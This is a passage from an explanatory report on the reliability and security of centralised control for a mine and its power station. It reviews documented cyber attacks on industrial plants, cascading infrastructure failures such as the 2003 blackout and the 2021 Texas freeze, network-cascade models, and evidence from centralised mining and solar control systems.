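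A fair test would run the same simulated plant under a conventional controller and an AI one, with and without an intruder, and record blackouts as well as energy produced. The example site would be a reasonable choice because the simulation could include the coal supply and the fans. The intruder should be able to study the controller first and wait until the plant is vulnerable, such as during the overhaul of a generating unit.

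None of the tests ran a working plant for months either, and even that would leave the blackout rate very uncertain. If blackouts happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. Three months without a blackout would therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 12 a year, or one a month. Showing with the same confidence that an AI controller causes fewer than one total blackout in ten years, the rate assumed earlier for a shared conventional controller, would take about 30 years without one.

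Thirty simulated copies of the plant could do this in a year, or less if the simulation and the AI model can both run faster than real time. But the simulation would include only the faults and attacks its designers had thought of. The calculation also assumes that trouble arrives at random, but an intruder can choose when to attack.

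## Case reports of attacks on power, mining and other plants

Attacks on working plants reveal things that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as how operators react and how long repairs take. For central control, the facts that matter about each attack are what the affected equipment had in common, what the intruder could reach through it, and what isolation or local operation prevented. Most of the accounts below come from courts, government agencies or the companies involved.

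### A sewage system controlled by radio

In 2000, Maroochy Shire, about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, had 142 sewage pumping stations. A small computer at each station started and stopped the pumps, took instructions from a control centre and sent back alarms. The instructions and alarms all went over one radio system.

Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for the supplier, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. The council then turned him down for a job. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, call him the "ultimate insider", although he had never worked for the council. On at least 46 occasions he drove around the shire with a laptop, a radio and one of the supplier's pumping-station computers and sent commands to the real stations.

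The stations shared a radio network that apparently accepted any message with a valid station number. Boden could therefore use the computer in his car to pose as a pumping station, without taking over the control centre. He could stop pumps, suppress alarms and cut stations off from the control centre. An investigator from the supplier traced some of the false messages to station 14, went there and found it working normally. He gave the real station a new number so that he could recognise any message from "station 14" as false, but the intruder soon switched to another number.

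The central computer had lost proper control of the pumps, so the council sent workers out to run them by hand. This limited the damage, but about 800,000 litres of sewage still overflowed on 26 March 2000, roughly 2 percent of what the shire treated in a day. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, puts the cost at 176,000 Australian dollars for the council and more than 500,000 for the supplier. A system designed to run from one room usually has too few staff to run every station by hand. An owner who plans to fall back on manual operation needs enough trained people on every shift to run the equipment that can't be left unattended.

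The evidence in this case is unusually good because a court examined it. Boden argued that malfunctions or mistakes by council staff could have caused some of the messages. Engineers testified that the similar messages he pointed to came from people trying to repair the damage. The record of the Queensland Court of Appeal (2002) lists 30 convictions, 27 of them for misusing a computer, and a two-year prison sentence.

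The accounts differ on how long the effects of the attack lasted. Abrams and Weiss write that the problems stopped when the police arrested Boden in April. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the problems had compounded so much that the number of faults did not return to normal until October. Both may be right, because removing an intruder doesn't restore the settings he changed.

### Dispatchers locked out in Ukraine

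On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The main public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. It describes the incidents as the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause power cuts.

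At each company, dispatchers in a control room could open breakers at many substations from their workstations. The intruders had stolen staff logins and had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They took over the workstations remotely, locked the dispatchers out and opened the breakers through the ordinary operator screens. They used malware to get in and to slow the repairs, but not to open the breakers.

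The number of substations is uncertain. SANS and E-ISAC give at least 27 for all three companies and suspect that this is too low. Their figures for Kyivoblenergo alone add up to 30. Idaho National Laboratory's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) gives more than 50.

The three companies used control software from three different vendors. This diversity didn't protect them, because the intruders needed no flaw in any of the products; they learned how each one worked and used it with an operator's permissions.

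In at least one company, the intruders also found the building's backup power supply on the network and set it to switch off during the blackout. They disabled the converters that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so dispatchers who got their workstations back would still have been unable to close the breakers remotely.

The substations could still be operated manually, and the companies restored supply within hours. Two months later they were still running their networks under restrictions. Most households can bear three hours without electricity, but an outage that long would force an evacuation of the example mine.

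SANS and E-ISAC suggest partitioning control of the grid among the operators' workstations, so that each can operate only one part. If one workstation can open only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, an intruder has to take over both to black out the whole area. Some control products can also set these limits by user.

### A safety controller with three channels

In the 2017 attack known as Triton, intruders tampered with a Tricon safety controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The Tricon has three channels that vote on each decision. Murray (2007), in *Invensys Tricon Communications*, a presentation for the manufacturer, describes it as having "No Single Point of Failure" and reports more than 7,000 systems in service and over 400 million hours without a failure to act when needed. That averages about six and a half years per system, an impressive record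 against breakdowns if the manufacturer's figures are accurate.

However, the three channels in this type of controller normally run the same program, so an intruder who can replace that program can change all three votes at once. The channels also shared the connection that engineers used to load the program. The intruders used that connection to reach the equipment that was supposed to stop the plant in an emergency. If they had succeeded, the plant might have kept running with no working protection and no sign of the problem on the operators' screens.

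The trade magazine Control Global calls the attack "ultimately unsuccessful". The controllers apparently detected a fault during the tampering and shut the plant down. Redundancy and self-checking therefore gave some protection even against intruders, though partly because the intruders made a mistake. The outcome also depended on the plant being safer when stopped, which is not true of a mine's main fan.

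The plant's controller was 17 years old, according to a speaker from its manufacturer quoted in Control Global. A buyer in 2000 would have had little reason to consider this kind of attack, and owners keep such equipment for decades.

### A metal producer and a copper mine

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. It usually affects office computers, but it can also disrupt production. In March 2019, a ransomware attack spread through the company-wide network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer that also generates hydroelectric power. Several plants that shaped metal for customers stopped because they depended on that network. The smelters kept running with more manual work. The company said its power stations ran on separate computer systems and were operating normally.

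Copper Mountain Mining, which ran an open-pit copper mine in British Columbia, announced a similar attack in December 2022. It isolated its operations and switched to manual processes where it could. It also shut down its ore-processing mill as a precaution while it checked whether the attack had affected the mill's control system. The mill was running again within about a week.

In the second case, production stopped because of doubt alone. If an office network and a control system share connections or logins, the owner can't quickly rule out that an intruder has moved from one to the other. Clearly separating the two is useful even when the intruder never tries to move between them, because the owner can keep the plant running with some confidence.

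At the example site, stopping the power station as a precaution would also stop the mine's fans. The owner would have to choose between evacuating the mine and running equipment that an intruder might control. A separate power supply for the fans would make that choice much easier.

### Three kinds of target in Poland

The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025, during a period of snow and low temperatures, are the best documented recent case. The attacker's targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and use the remaining heat to warm homes.

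| Target | What was shared or central | What the attacker reached | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Default passwords and probably reused accounts | Equipment connecting the farms to grid companies | Generation did not need the connection |
| Large heat and power plant | Administrator accounts for the whole office network | More than 100 computers | Security software stopped the destruction of data |
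| Smaller heat and power plant | A grid company's private mobile network | Controllers for a turbine and water treatment | Operators reloaded saved programs |

At the farms, the attacker damaged the controllers that reported to the grid companies and carried out their commands. Most farms had controllers from Hitachi, and others had controllers from the Polish company Mikronika. CERT Polska found that both makes were running with default credentials, so having two suppliers made little difference. The farms were vulnerable in the same way because of how people had installed and configured the equipment.

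The attack shows that a farm can keep generating without its remote connection, but it does not show that the farm's local controls could withstand a determined attempt to stop the turbines. CERT Polska judges that the attacker had enough access to risk disrupting generation. In two cases, the attacker also disabled relays that detect and isolate electrical faults. According to CERT Polska, losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the national grid at the time, because they supplied only a small part of its power. The example site has no comparable reserve.

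Polish grid companies usually require their SCADA systems to communicate with farms over a serial link, which carries only messages in an industrial protocol, while an ordinary network connection can carry almost anything. CERT Polska concludes that this made it less likely that an intruder at a farm could attack the grid company directly. The intruder could still cut the link, however. Every farm used converters to connect serial equipment to its network, and these also accepted default passwords. The attacker disabled all the converters within reach, which cut contact between the farms and the grid company.

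The large heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity there began in March 2025, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was responsible for all of it. The attacker obtained administrator accounts that gave access to the organisation's whole network, and showed particular interest in computers with "scada" in their names. On 29 December the attacker used the network's central administration system to send data-destroying software to the other computers.

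Companies use that system to change settings on every computer at once, so it acts as a central controller for office equipment. It saves a great deal of work, but it also let one intruder send the same destructive order to more than 100 machines. Security software installed across the plant's network detected the program altering files and stopped it, then stopped a second attempt later that day. The case therefore offers some support for both sides of the argument about centralisation, since the owner suffered from having one set of accounts that could command everything but benefited from having one good defence everywhere.

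### The side entrance to the smaller plant

The second plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did worse. Its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water shut down at about 7 a.m. on the same day. CERT Polska published the full explanation only in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

The attacker had reached the plant through a wind farm. Both sites had devices with SIM cards for a private mobile network managed by the grid company. Traffic on such a network doesn't pass over the open internet, so owners tend to trust it. The grid company needed to exchange data with each site, but the network's settings also let any device on it contact any other. The attacker used the farm's mobile router to find a PLC at the plant that still accepted its default password. That PLC was connected to the plant's SCADA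 system and to the networks of its industrial equipment.

Two other protections worked but didn't prevent the attack. The plant's main firewall withstood several login attempts on two days. The farm had complied with the grid company's rule about serial communication, but its router also had an ordinary network connection to the farm's firewall, which the attacker controlled. No rule covered that connection. Each owner could have inspected its own site and missed the route between the two sites.

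This case is hard to handle in the reliability calculations because a wind farm and a heating plant have different machinery and do different jobs, so an analyst would have little reason to expect a common-cause failure. The coupling factor was a setting in a third party's network. CERT Polska surveyed users of such networks and found that the same setting was common in Poland, and it believes the setting is widespread elsewhere.

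The attacker spent about a week exploring the plant's network before putting PLCs from three Siemens product lines into stop mode and setting passwords to keep the operators from restarting them. The operators began repairs at about 7:30, while the attacker remained active in the network until about 10:10. The operators reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded saved copies of the programs. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

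Saved programs and people who knew how to load them helped more here than a second controller would have, because a spare PLC on the same network with the same access would probably have stopped too. However, the quick repair involved resetting the PLCs, which erased their logs, and the manufacturer could not recover them.

At the example site, the owner might give the mine and the station separate gateways and passwords, as suggested earlier, but install mobile devices from one provider in both. The driverless trucks, a remote fan monitor and a meter at the station might then all share one private network. CERT Polska recommends blocking contact between devices on such a network unless they need it. It also advises trusting a private network outside the owner's control no more than the internet.

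### Who attacked Poland

Accounts disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found a large overlap between the servers and routers used in the attack and those used in earlier campaigns by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and other companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. If that group was responsible, this would be its first publicly described destructive attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* (2026) describes the campaign as attributed to Sandworm, a group backed by the Russian state. CERT Polska found similarities between the destructive software and Sandworm's earlier tools, but considered them too general to identify the author and left open whether Sandworm took part in the attack.

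Official attribution is firmer for the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016, updated 2021) attributes to the Russian state. Attribution matters to governments and to an owner judging whether an attacker will come back. It matters less for the design of the plant, because default passwords and an open private network would have been just as useful to either group.

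### A small British generator

In the summer of 2026, British newspapers reported that a cyber attack had shut down a power plant. Few facts have been confirmed. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, said that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name, and that the government had afterwards briefed energy company heads and sent them advice.

The remaining case reports come from the press. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) cites the *Telegraph*'s sources for both the four-day outage in July and the suspicion that Iranian hackers were responsible. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’* (2026) adds that the plant seems to have been a small gas generator. Both publications say the attack had no noticeable effect on the wider power supply. The attack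 happened around the same time as attacks on the controllers of American water utilities, but nobody has published evidence that those attacks used the same method as the one on the plant.

For this generator too, nobody has published which systems were shared or central, or which ones the intruder reached. The four days could mean that the attackers destroyed equipment, or that a careful owner checked everything before restarting, as Copper Mountain did. The only useful fact for central control is that other generators covered the loss, because isolation between power stations protected them from whatever went wrong inside this one. The example mine has no other generators to fall back on.

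### What never becomes a case report

Staff at the smaller Polish plant mistook the attack for a contractor's error because maintenance was under way at the time. The Record (2026), a cybersecurity news service, describes their message to the authorities as a low-priority report, sent only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks on the same day, and needed more than three months to find the cause. A similar attack on a day with no others might have been recorded as a contractor's error. At Maroochy, too, the engineers first suspected faulty installation, and the system kept no logs that they could have used to correct this.

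Intruders also destroy evidence. In Ukraine they deleted logs, and in Poland they wrecked the PLC through which they had entered the smaller plant. Owners and governments then withhold some of the remaining evidence, for example to protect an investigation or a share price. Both practices make successful, carefully hidden attacks less likely to become public than clumsy ones.

Several reports about one attack may also rest on the same evidence. SANS and E-ISAC worked largely from public accounts of the Ukrainian attack, including the official American alert, which drew on interviews with staff at the companies. Idaho National Laboratory also relied on published information, so the agreement between the two reports on 225,000 customers confirms the figure less strongly than two separate investigations would.

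Selective reporting is a particular problem for judging central control. Suppose attackers stop ten centrally controlled plants and ten separately controlled ones in a year. If each central failure blacks out a town, perhaps eight of the ten reach the news. If each separate failure stops only one generator, perhaps one of the ten does. A reader who counted the reports would conclude that central control was eight times as dangerous, although attackers had stopped the same number of each. The central failures would have done more harm, but the count would misrepresent how often they happened.

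Case reports also lack a comparison group. Nobody knows how many Polish farms had default passwords and were not attacked, or how many had changed them and were attacked anyway. Without those numbers, one can't tell how much changing a default password reduces the risk.

Such a comparison is possible in principle, because the grid companies know which sites connect to their private mobile networks and could record each site's passwords and router connections, and whether the attacker tried to get in. Data from even a few hundred sites, including those where nothing happened, would give a first estimate of how much each precaution helped.

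## Accidents in which control, fuel and power failed together

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, some of them for four days. No intruder caused it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its beginning to Ohio, where alarm software failed at the electricity company FirstEnergy.

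### A backup that inherited the fault

FirstEnergy's operators watched their grid through an energy management system, which is a SCADA system with extra programs for running a power grid. One of these programs compared incoming readings with set limits and raised alarms. Shortly after 14:14 it stalled while processing an alarm, and new readings accumulated until they overflowed the memory set aside for them.

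The server running the alarm program failed at 14:41, because of the stalled program, a queue of data for remote terminals, or both. A backup server took over automatically, as designed, but the alarm program was still stalled when it transferred, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Unlike the Tandem computers described earlier, FirstEnergy's two servers ended up in the same bad state. A fault like this has a β of 1 in the beta-factor model.

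Technicians restarted the primary server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected program running, but the alarm program was still frozen. FirstEnergy and the supplier worked out later that day that only a "cold" restart of the whole system would have fixed it. The technicians had discussed a cold restart with the operators that afternoon and decided against it, partly because the operators would have seen even less of the grid until it finished.

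### What the operators could not see

To the operators, a failed alarm program looked the same as a healthy grid. The rest of the system still collected valid measurements, but someone would have had to search many screens to find the important ones. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Several paper charts kept scrolling and drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

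The failing servers automatically paged the computer staff, who didn't tell the operators. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the company had no system for detecting that its alarms had stopped. The computer staff didn't learn that the alarms had stopped until an operator told them at 15:42, almost an hour and a half later.

By then three major transmission lines had failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each had touched an overgrown tree while carrying less than its rated load, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring company, AEP, had called at 14:32 about an earlier, brief trip on one of these lines, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own system showed nothing wrong. FirstEnergy's computers were still sending accurate data to other organisations, which therefore had better information about its grid than its own control room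 did.

A fourth major line tripped at 16:05:57, an hour after the first. About six minutes later, parts of the north-eastern grid had separated into electrical islands. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented, and also blamed poor tree trimming, an inadequate understanding of the grid and weak support from the regional coordinator. The alarm failure deprived FirstEnergy's operators of most of the hour in which they might have contained the trouble, but did not start it.

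An owner can guard against silent failure quite cheaply. At the example site, the alarm program could send a test signal every minute to a small separate device, which would sound a horn if the signal stopped. Checking only that the server is running would not be enough, because FirstEnergy's restarted server passed its own diagnostics.

### Gas and electricity in Texas

FirstEnergy's operators could not monitor a grid that still had power. In February 2021, by contrast, extreme cold in Texas and neighbouring states cut fuel and power together. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by the US energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability standards body NERC, counts 4,124 outages, reductions in output and failures to start at 1,045 generating units. The table covers the whole affected region, and its figures for "other fuel problems" and "other causes" are calculated by subtraction.

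| Cause | Share of generator failures |
|---|---|
| Freezing equipment | 44.2% |
| Natural gas supply | 27.3% |
| Other fuel problems | 4.1% |
| Mechanical and electrical faults | 21% |
| Other causes | About 3% |

Early on 15 February, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, began ordering blackouts to balance demand with the shrinking supply. At one point its operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire grid. They succeeded, but later that day had to cut off 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages.

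Gas production and processing also need electricity. ERCOT decided how much demand to cut, and local electricity companies chose which circuits to switch off. Those companies had lists of critical customers whose power should stay on, but most of the gas production and processing sites the investigators surveyed were not on them. Some blackouts therefore cut power to sites that supplied fuel to power stations. ERCOT had not anticipated this.

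Loss of power caused 23.5 percent of the fall in gas production (the report's next paragraph gives 21.5 percent), and freezing and other weather effects caused 58 percent. If gas shortages at power stations were in proportion to the fall in production, power cuts at gas sites caused about 6 percent (0.235 × 0.273) of all the generator failures. This estimate is rough because pipeline pressure and the terms of fuel contracts also affected who received gas.

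The deliberate blackouts account for an unknown part of that 6 percent, because storm damage was cutting power to gas sites at the same time and FERC and NERC could not separate the two causes. They found that 60 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel supply problems had already suffered outages or other failures before the deliberate blackouts began. The cold therefore started the emergency, and the dependence of gas and electricity on each other made it worse.

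A single controller with a complete view of both systems could have spared the gas sites, but separate operators can also do this by sharing information. In a neighbouring grid region, two transmission operators contacted gas companies during the storm and either left the companies' circuits on or checked that they had generators on site. Texas later passed a law requiring a committee to map the electricity supply chain and identify critical facilities. A shared, up-to-date list of these facilities can provide much of the benefit of central coordination without giving one program control of both systems.

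### When the power company warned the mines

In January 2008, an electricity shortage stopped mines in South Africa. The state company Eskom supplied nearly all the country's electricity, mostly from coal. Its coal stocks were low, heavy rain had soaked much of the coal, and it had too little spare generating capacity. When Eskom warned its largest customers that it could not guarantee their supply, the big gold and platinum companies stopped underground production. Deep mines rely on electric hoists and fans, so a sudden power cut could have trapped people underground. The mines began returning to work several days later on a reduced supply.

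The companies stopped production after only a warning, because they could not safely keep people underground when the power might fail. Stopping also relieved the grid, since the mines used a lot of electricity. Most of the affected production was gold and platinum, so the stoppage didn't deprive Eskom of much fuel. At the example site, stopping the mine would save up to 37 MW, but it would also stop the coal supply.

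### A model in which dependence causes collapse

Network theorists have studied more generally whether two systems that depend on each other are more fragile than either would be alone. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks, A and B, which could represent power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station needs one particular computer for control, and that computer needs the power station for electricity. The model then works as follows:

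1. A random share of the power stations fails, and so do the computers that depend on them.
2. The losses break the power network into separate clusters. Only the largest cluster keeps working, and the stations outside it fail along with their computers.
3. Those losses break up the computer network. Again only its largest cluster survives, and more power stations fail.
4. The failures pass back and forth until both networks stop shrinking.

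*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with the same title, gives an example in which the failure of one power station leads to a blackout across more than half the system.

The mathematics is simplest when the links within each network are random. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and s the chance that a surviving node's links connect it to the working core of its own network. For a single network,

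s = 1 − e^(−kps)

and the share of all nodes still working at the end is ps. In the interdependent pair, a node must be connected to the core in both networks, so the equation becomes

s = 1 − e^(−kps²)

and the share still working is ps². The table applies these equations to networks with an average of four links per node.

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent pair |
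|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0 |
| 70% | 9% | 0 |

When 40 percent of the nodes fail at first, the share still working in the pair drops from 60 percent to 53, 43, 39 and 36 percent in successive rounds, and eventually to zero. A single network collapses only when kp falls below 1, but the pair collapses below about 2.46. With four links per node, these thresholds correspond to initial losses of 75 and 39 percent. The pair also collapses with less warning. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network breaks down continuously, while interdependent networks collapse abruptly. Just before the pair in this example collapses, 31 percent of its nodes are still working.

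Hubs, which are nodes with unusually many links, hold a single network together after random failures. They do this much less well in an interdependent pair of networks, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, among interdependent networks with the same average number of links, those with a wider spread between hubs and poorly connected nodes were more vulnerable. A central controller is a hub, and its many connections don't protect it if its electricity comes through one weak cable.

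### Why a more realistic model gave the opposite result

In this model, dependence can only do harm. A computer never helps a power station keep running, and a station outside the largest cluster always stops. In real grids, some parts can run as electrical islands or, like the Polish wind and solar farms, without contact with a control centre. When a power line in a real grid fails, its power moves to parallel lines, so the next failure may be hundreds of miles away.

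*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) included these power flows in a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. The grid was paired with a communication network of similar layout, which carried measurements to a control centre that could order rapid reductions in generation or demand to prevent overloads. The researchers disabled 5 percent of the nodes at random, varied the share of grid nodes connected to the communication network, and measured how much demand the grid could still serve. They tried three versions of the link between the networks.

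| Version | What happens when one side fails | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication equipment keeps running on batteries | The grid survives better |
| Non-ideal | Communication equipment may fail where the grid has shed load | The grid survives better |
| Vulnerable | Losing communication immediately stops the generation and demand it controls | The grid survives worse |

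In the first two versions the grid did best when every node was connected. In the third it did best with no connections, as in the simpler model. Korkali and colleagues considered the third version unrealistic, because engineers try to prevent power and communication failures from causing each other.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that connecting two power grids can reduce the risk of large cascades, but only up to a point. In one case, adding some connections cut the chance of a large cascade by 70 percent, because each grid could absorb extra load from the other. Adding too many increased the risk again, partly because large failures in one grid spread to the other.

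Much of the disagreement is about what each connection does and what happens when it breaks. Central control is likely to help if it prevents overloads, its own equipment has backup power, and the plant can keep running safely without it. It is likely to do harm if a lost signal stops the generators. During planned maintenance, an owner can disconnect the controller's power supply to test the backup, or disconnect the controller to test whether the plant keeps running safely.

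Even the more realistic model overstates how well central control works. Its control centre chooses the best action whenever it can exchange messages with the equipment, but FirstEnergy's operators had working connections and still missed the danger. The failures in the model are also random, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

### A lost network and a faulty update

Losing contact with a central system can cause trouble even when the safe state is to stop. In February 2019, a driverless truck ran into a parked one at low speed at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia, after a fault in the site's wireless network. Nobody was hurt, and Fortescue said that the autonomous system had not failed. For safety purposes, though, the trucks and their network are parts of one system. Few technical details are public, so the accident is weak evidence of how often such failures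 happen. Tests of the trucks at the example site should include losing and regaining the network connection, since vehicles may have moved in the meantime.

Central control also includes the power to change software on many computers at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and many other organisations that had little in common except this product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand.

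Installing updates on the backup server later than on the main one gives the owner time to notice a fault, but leaves the backup without the newest protection for a while. Avoiding security software altogether would be a poor response, since such software protected the large Polish heat and power plant.

### A day without the controller

Suppose a faulty update stops the example site's controller at 6 a.m., when the three generating units are producing 15 MW each. The local controllers keep following their last set points, so the generators, fans and pumps continue to run. The driverless trucks stop, and no new coal reaches the station.

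The operators take an hour and a half to realise what has happened, about as long as FirstEnergy's operators took to report their alarm failure. This period is the most dangerous part of the day because, if one unit fails, the controller cannot shed the extra 5 MW, and the fans could stop unless local relays shed it.

| Time | What happens | Load afterwards | Coal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 a.m. | The controller stops | 45 MW | 2,160 MWh |
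| 7:30 a.m. | Operators switch off 5 MW by hand | 40 MW | 2,093 MWh |
| 10:00 a.m. | They shut down most mining equipment | 20 MW | 1,993 MWh |
| 6:00 a.m. next day | They cut back to ventilation and pumping | 8 MW | 1,593 MWh |

Switching off the first 5 MW helps most, because the site can then lose any one unit without overloading the others. At 20 MW it can lose two of the three, but with no spare capacity. The coal left after 24 hours could supply the 8 MW essential load for at most another 199 hours, or about eight days. The actual time would be shorter, for the reasons given earlier.

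If the generating units were instead designed to stop when they lost contact with the controller, as in the vulnerable version of the Polish grid model, all three would stop at 6 a.m. Under the US rule, evacuation of the mine would begin at 6:15. The station would have two days' worth of coal but no outside power to restart with, so it would need a black start, meaning a start without grid electricity.

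If the controller stayed down for longer, the operators would have to change their list of essential equipment. Conveyors can safely be off for a day, but the station will eventually need the coal they carry. If the operators kept treating conveyors as non-essential, as the Texas electricity companies treated many gas sites, the fans would lose power when the coal ran out. Before the eight days were up, the operators would therefore need a way to run the conveyors and bring in coal without the central controller.

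## Field measurements and surveys of central control

The example site is an extreme case because a single controller runs both a mine and the power station that feeds it. Real owners have mostly centralised one industry at a time. A large mining company can run more than a dozen mines from one room, and solar equipment companies can reach millions of installations through their own servers. Owners rarely publish how much equipment depends on each of these centres, and many of the available figures come from companies that sell security.

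### One room for seventeen mines

The mining company Rio Tinto runs its iron ore operations in Western Australia's Pilbara region from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 km away. According to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, the centre covers 17 mines, more than 360 driverless trucks, nearly 40 driverless drills and a mostly driverless railway. Its staff also control plant and port equipment. Each human controller supervises about 25 driverless trucks, so about 15 people could supervise them all. In a 2026 job advertisement, Rio Tinto describes the trucks, trains and drills as operated "from a single location".

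The trucks follow pre-defined courses without needing instructions from Perth for every turn, and they stop when their lasers and radars detect obstacles. Anyone who drives into their area first logs on to a shared positioning system, and a controller confirms by radio that the vehicle is visible. The trucks then slow down or stop to keep clear of it. The driver's safety therefore depends partly on the shared system having the vehicle's correct position, and the trucks' own sensors provide a second layer of protection.

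A single control room may use several programs and passwords, and Rio Tinto's advertisement doesn't explain how the company divides them. The mines also share a railway. *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara* describes driverless trains that carry ore from 16 mines over 1,700 km of track. If the railway's control system failed, the mines could presumably keep digging only until they ran out of room to store the ore.

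The BBC cites an estimate by the research company GlobalData that the world has more than 2,000 driverless mining trucks, about four times as many as four years earlier. Caterpillar and Komatsu make most of them, so a fault in either company's software could affect mines with different owners.

### Which gains come from the central room

Matthew Holcz, who manages Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, told the BBC that automation had made them significantly safer and about 15 percent more productive. Driverless machines keep working through breaks and shift changes, and the trucks can go faster when fewer people are around. *Rio Tinto chooses Caterpillar for autonomous fleet at Koodaideri mine* mentions productivity gains of over 30 percent at mines that use Caterpillar's system. Both figures come from companies with an interest in the result.

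The safety claim has some independent support. Robin Burgess-Limerick, a professor at the University of Queensland, analysed incidents with autonomous equipment that mines had reported to regulators. He told the BBC that automation was bringing a "step change" in safety, but he also found that poorly designed screens had left field staff unaware of what was happening around them and that trucks had lost their grip on wet roads. He warned that controllers can be overloaded and that people may take risks because they trust the trucks to stop. A union official described a driverless train that ran into the back of a broken-down one while workers were repairing its front end, though they got out in time. Measuring the improvement would also require injury rates per hour worked, with and without drivers.

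Most of these gains come from removing the drivers, which an owner could do with a separate control room at each mine. In *Remote control*, an article more than a decade old, Dyson describes gains from the central room itself. Managers who could see the whole operation at once found that the machines emptying rail wagons at the ports were holding up everything else. The company also credited further improvements to seating together plant controllers who would otherwise never have spoken to each other. However, finding a bottleneck requires only readings, so a room that monitors equipment without controlling it could provide part of the central room's benefit.

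### Millions of solar plants on a few cloud services

Solar power is often managed centrally, even though its panels are spread over millions of roofs. Each installation has an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current and controls how much power goes out. Owners, installers and makers usually monitor and adjust small inverters through a cloud service, which runs on the maker's or another company's servers. Andreas Ulbig of RWTH Aachen University told the German broadcaster DW that nobody could operate millions of such units manually, so some central management is unavoidable.

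Large solar farms more often have a control room run by their owner or a contractor. According to Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* (2025), an attack on an American power company in March 2019 kept restarting a firewall for 12 hours. The operators lost the ability to monitor 500 MW of wind and solar generation in several parts of the country, although the equipment kept generating.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways into the cloud services. *DIVD exposes vulnerabilities in solar panels and inverters* (Sterk, 2022) describes how the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure got into a management account at Solarman, a Chinese company that runs one of the largest services, using a "Super Admin" password that had leaked onto GitHub, a code-sharing website. The password gave access to the management of nearly a million installations.

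In 2024, the security company Bitdefender found software flaws in the same service and a related one run by the inverter maker Deye. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* explains that the flaws gave access to every account, including those that installers use to change voltage and other settings. The companies fixed the flaws before Bitdefender published them, and Solarman told DW that it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

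Bitdefender puts the capacity connected to Solarman's service at 195 GW, or 20 percent of the world's solar power. DW's *How hackers capture your solar panels and cause grid havoc* (2025) gives the same 195 GW as nearly 10 percent. These shares imply world totals of 975 GW and about 2,000 GW, respectively. The lower share is more plausible, because the International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) estimates present capacity at almost 3,000 GW, of which 195 GW would be about 7 percent.

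The 195 GW figure comes from Solarman's advertising. It averages almost 100 kW for each of the two million plants that Bitdefender mentions, while a home solar system usually has 5 to 15 kW. Either the service includes many large plants or the figure is too high.

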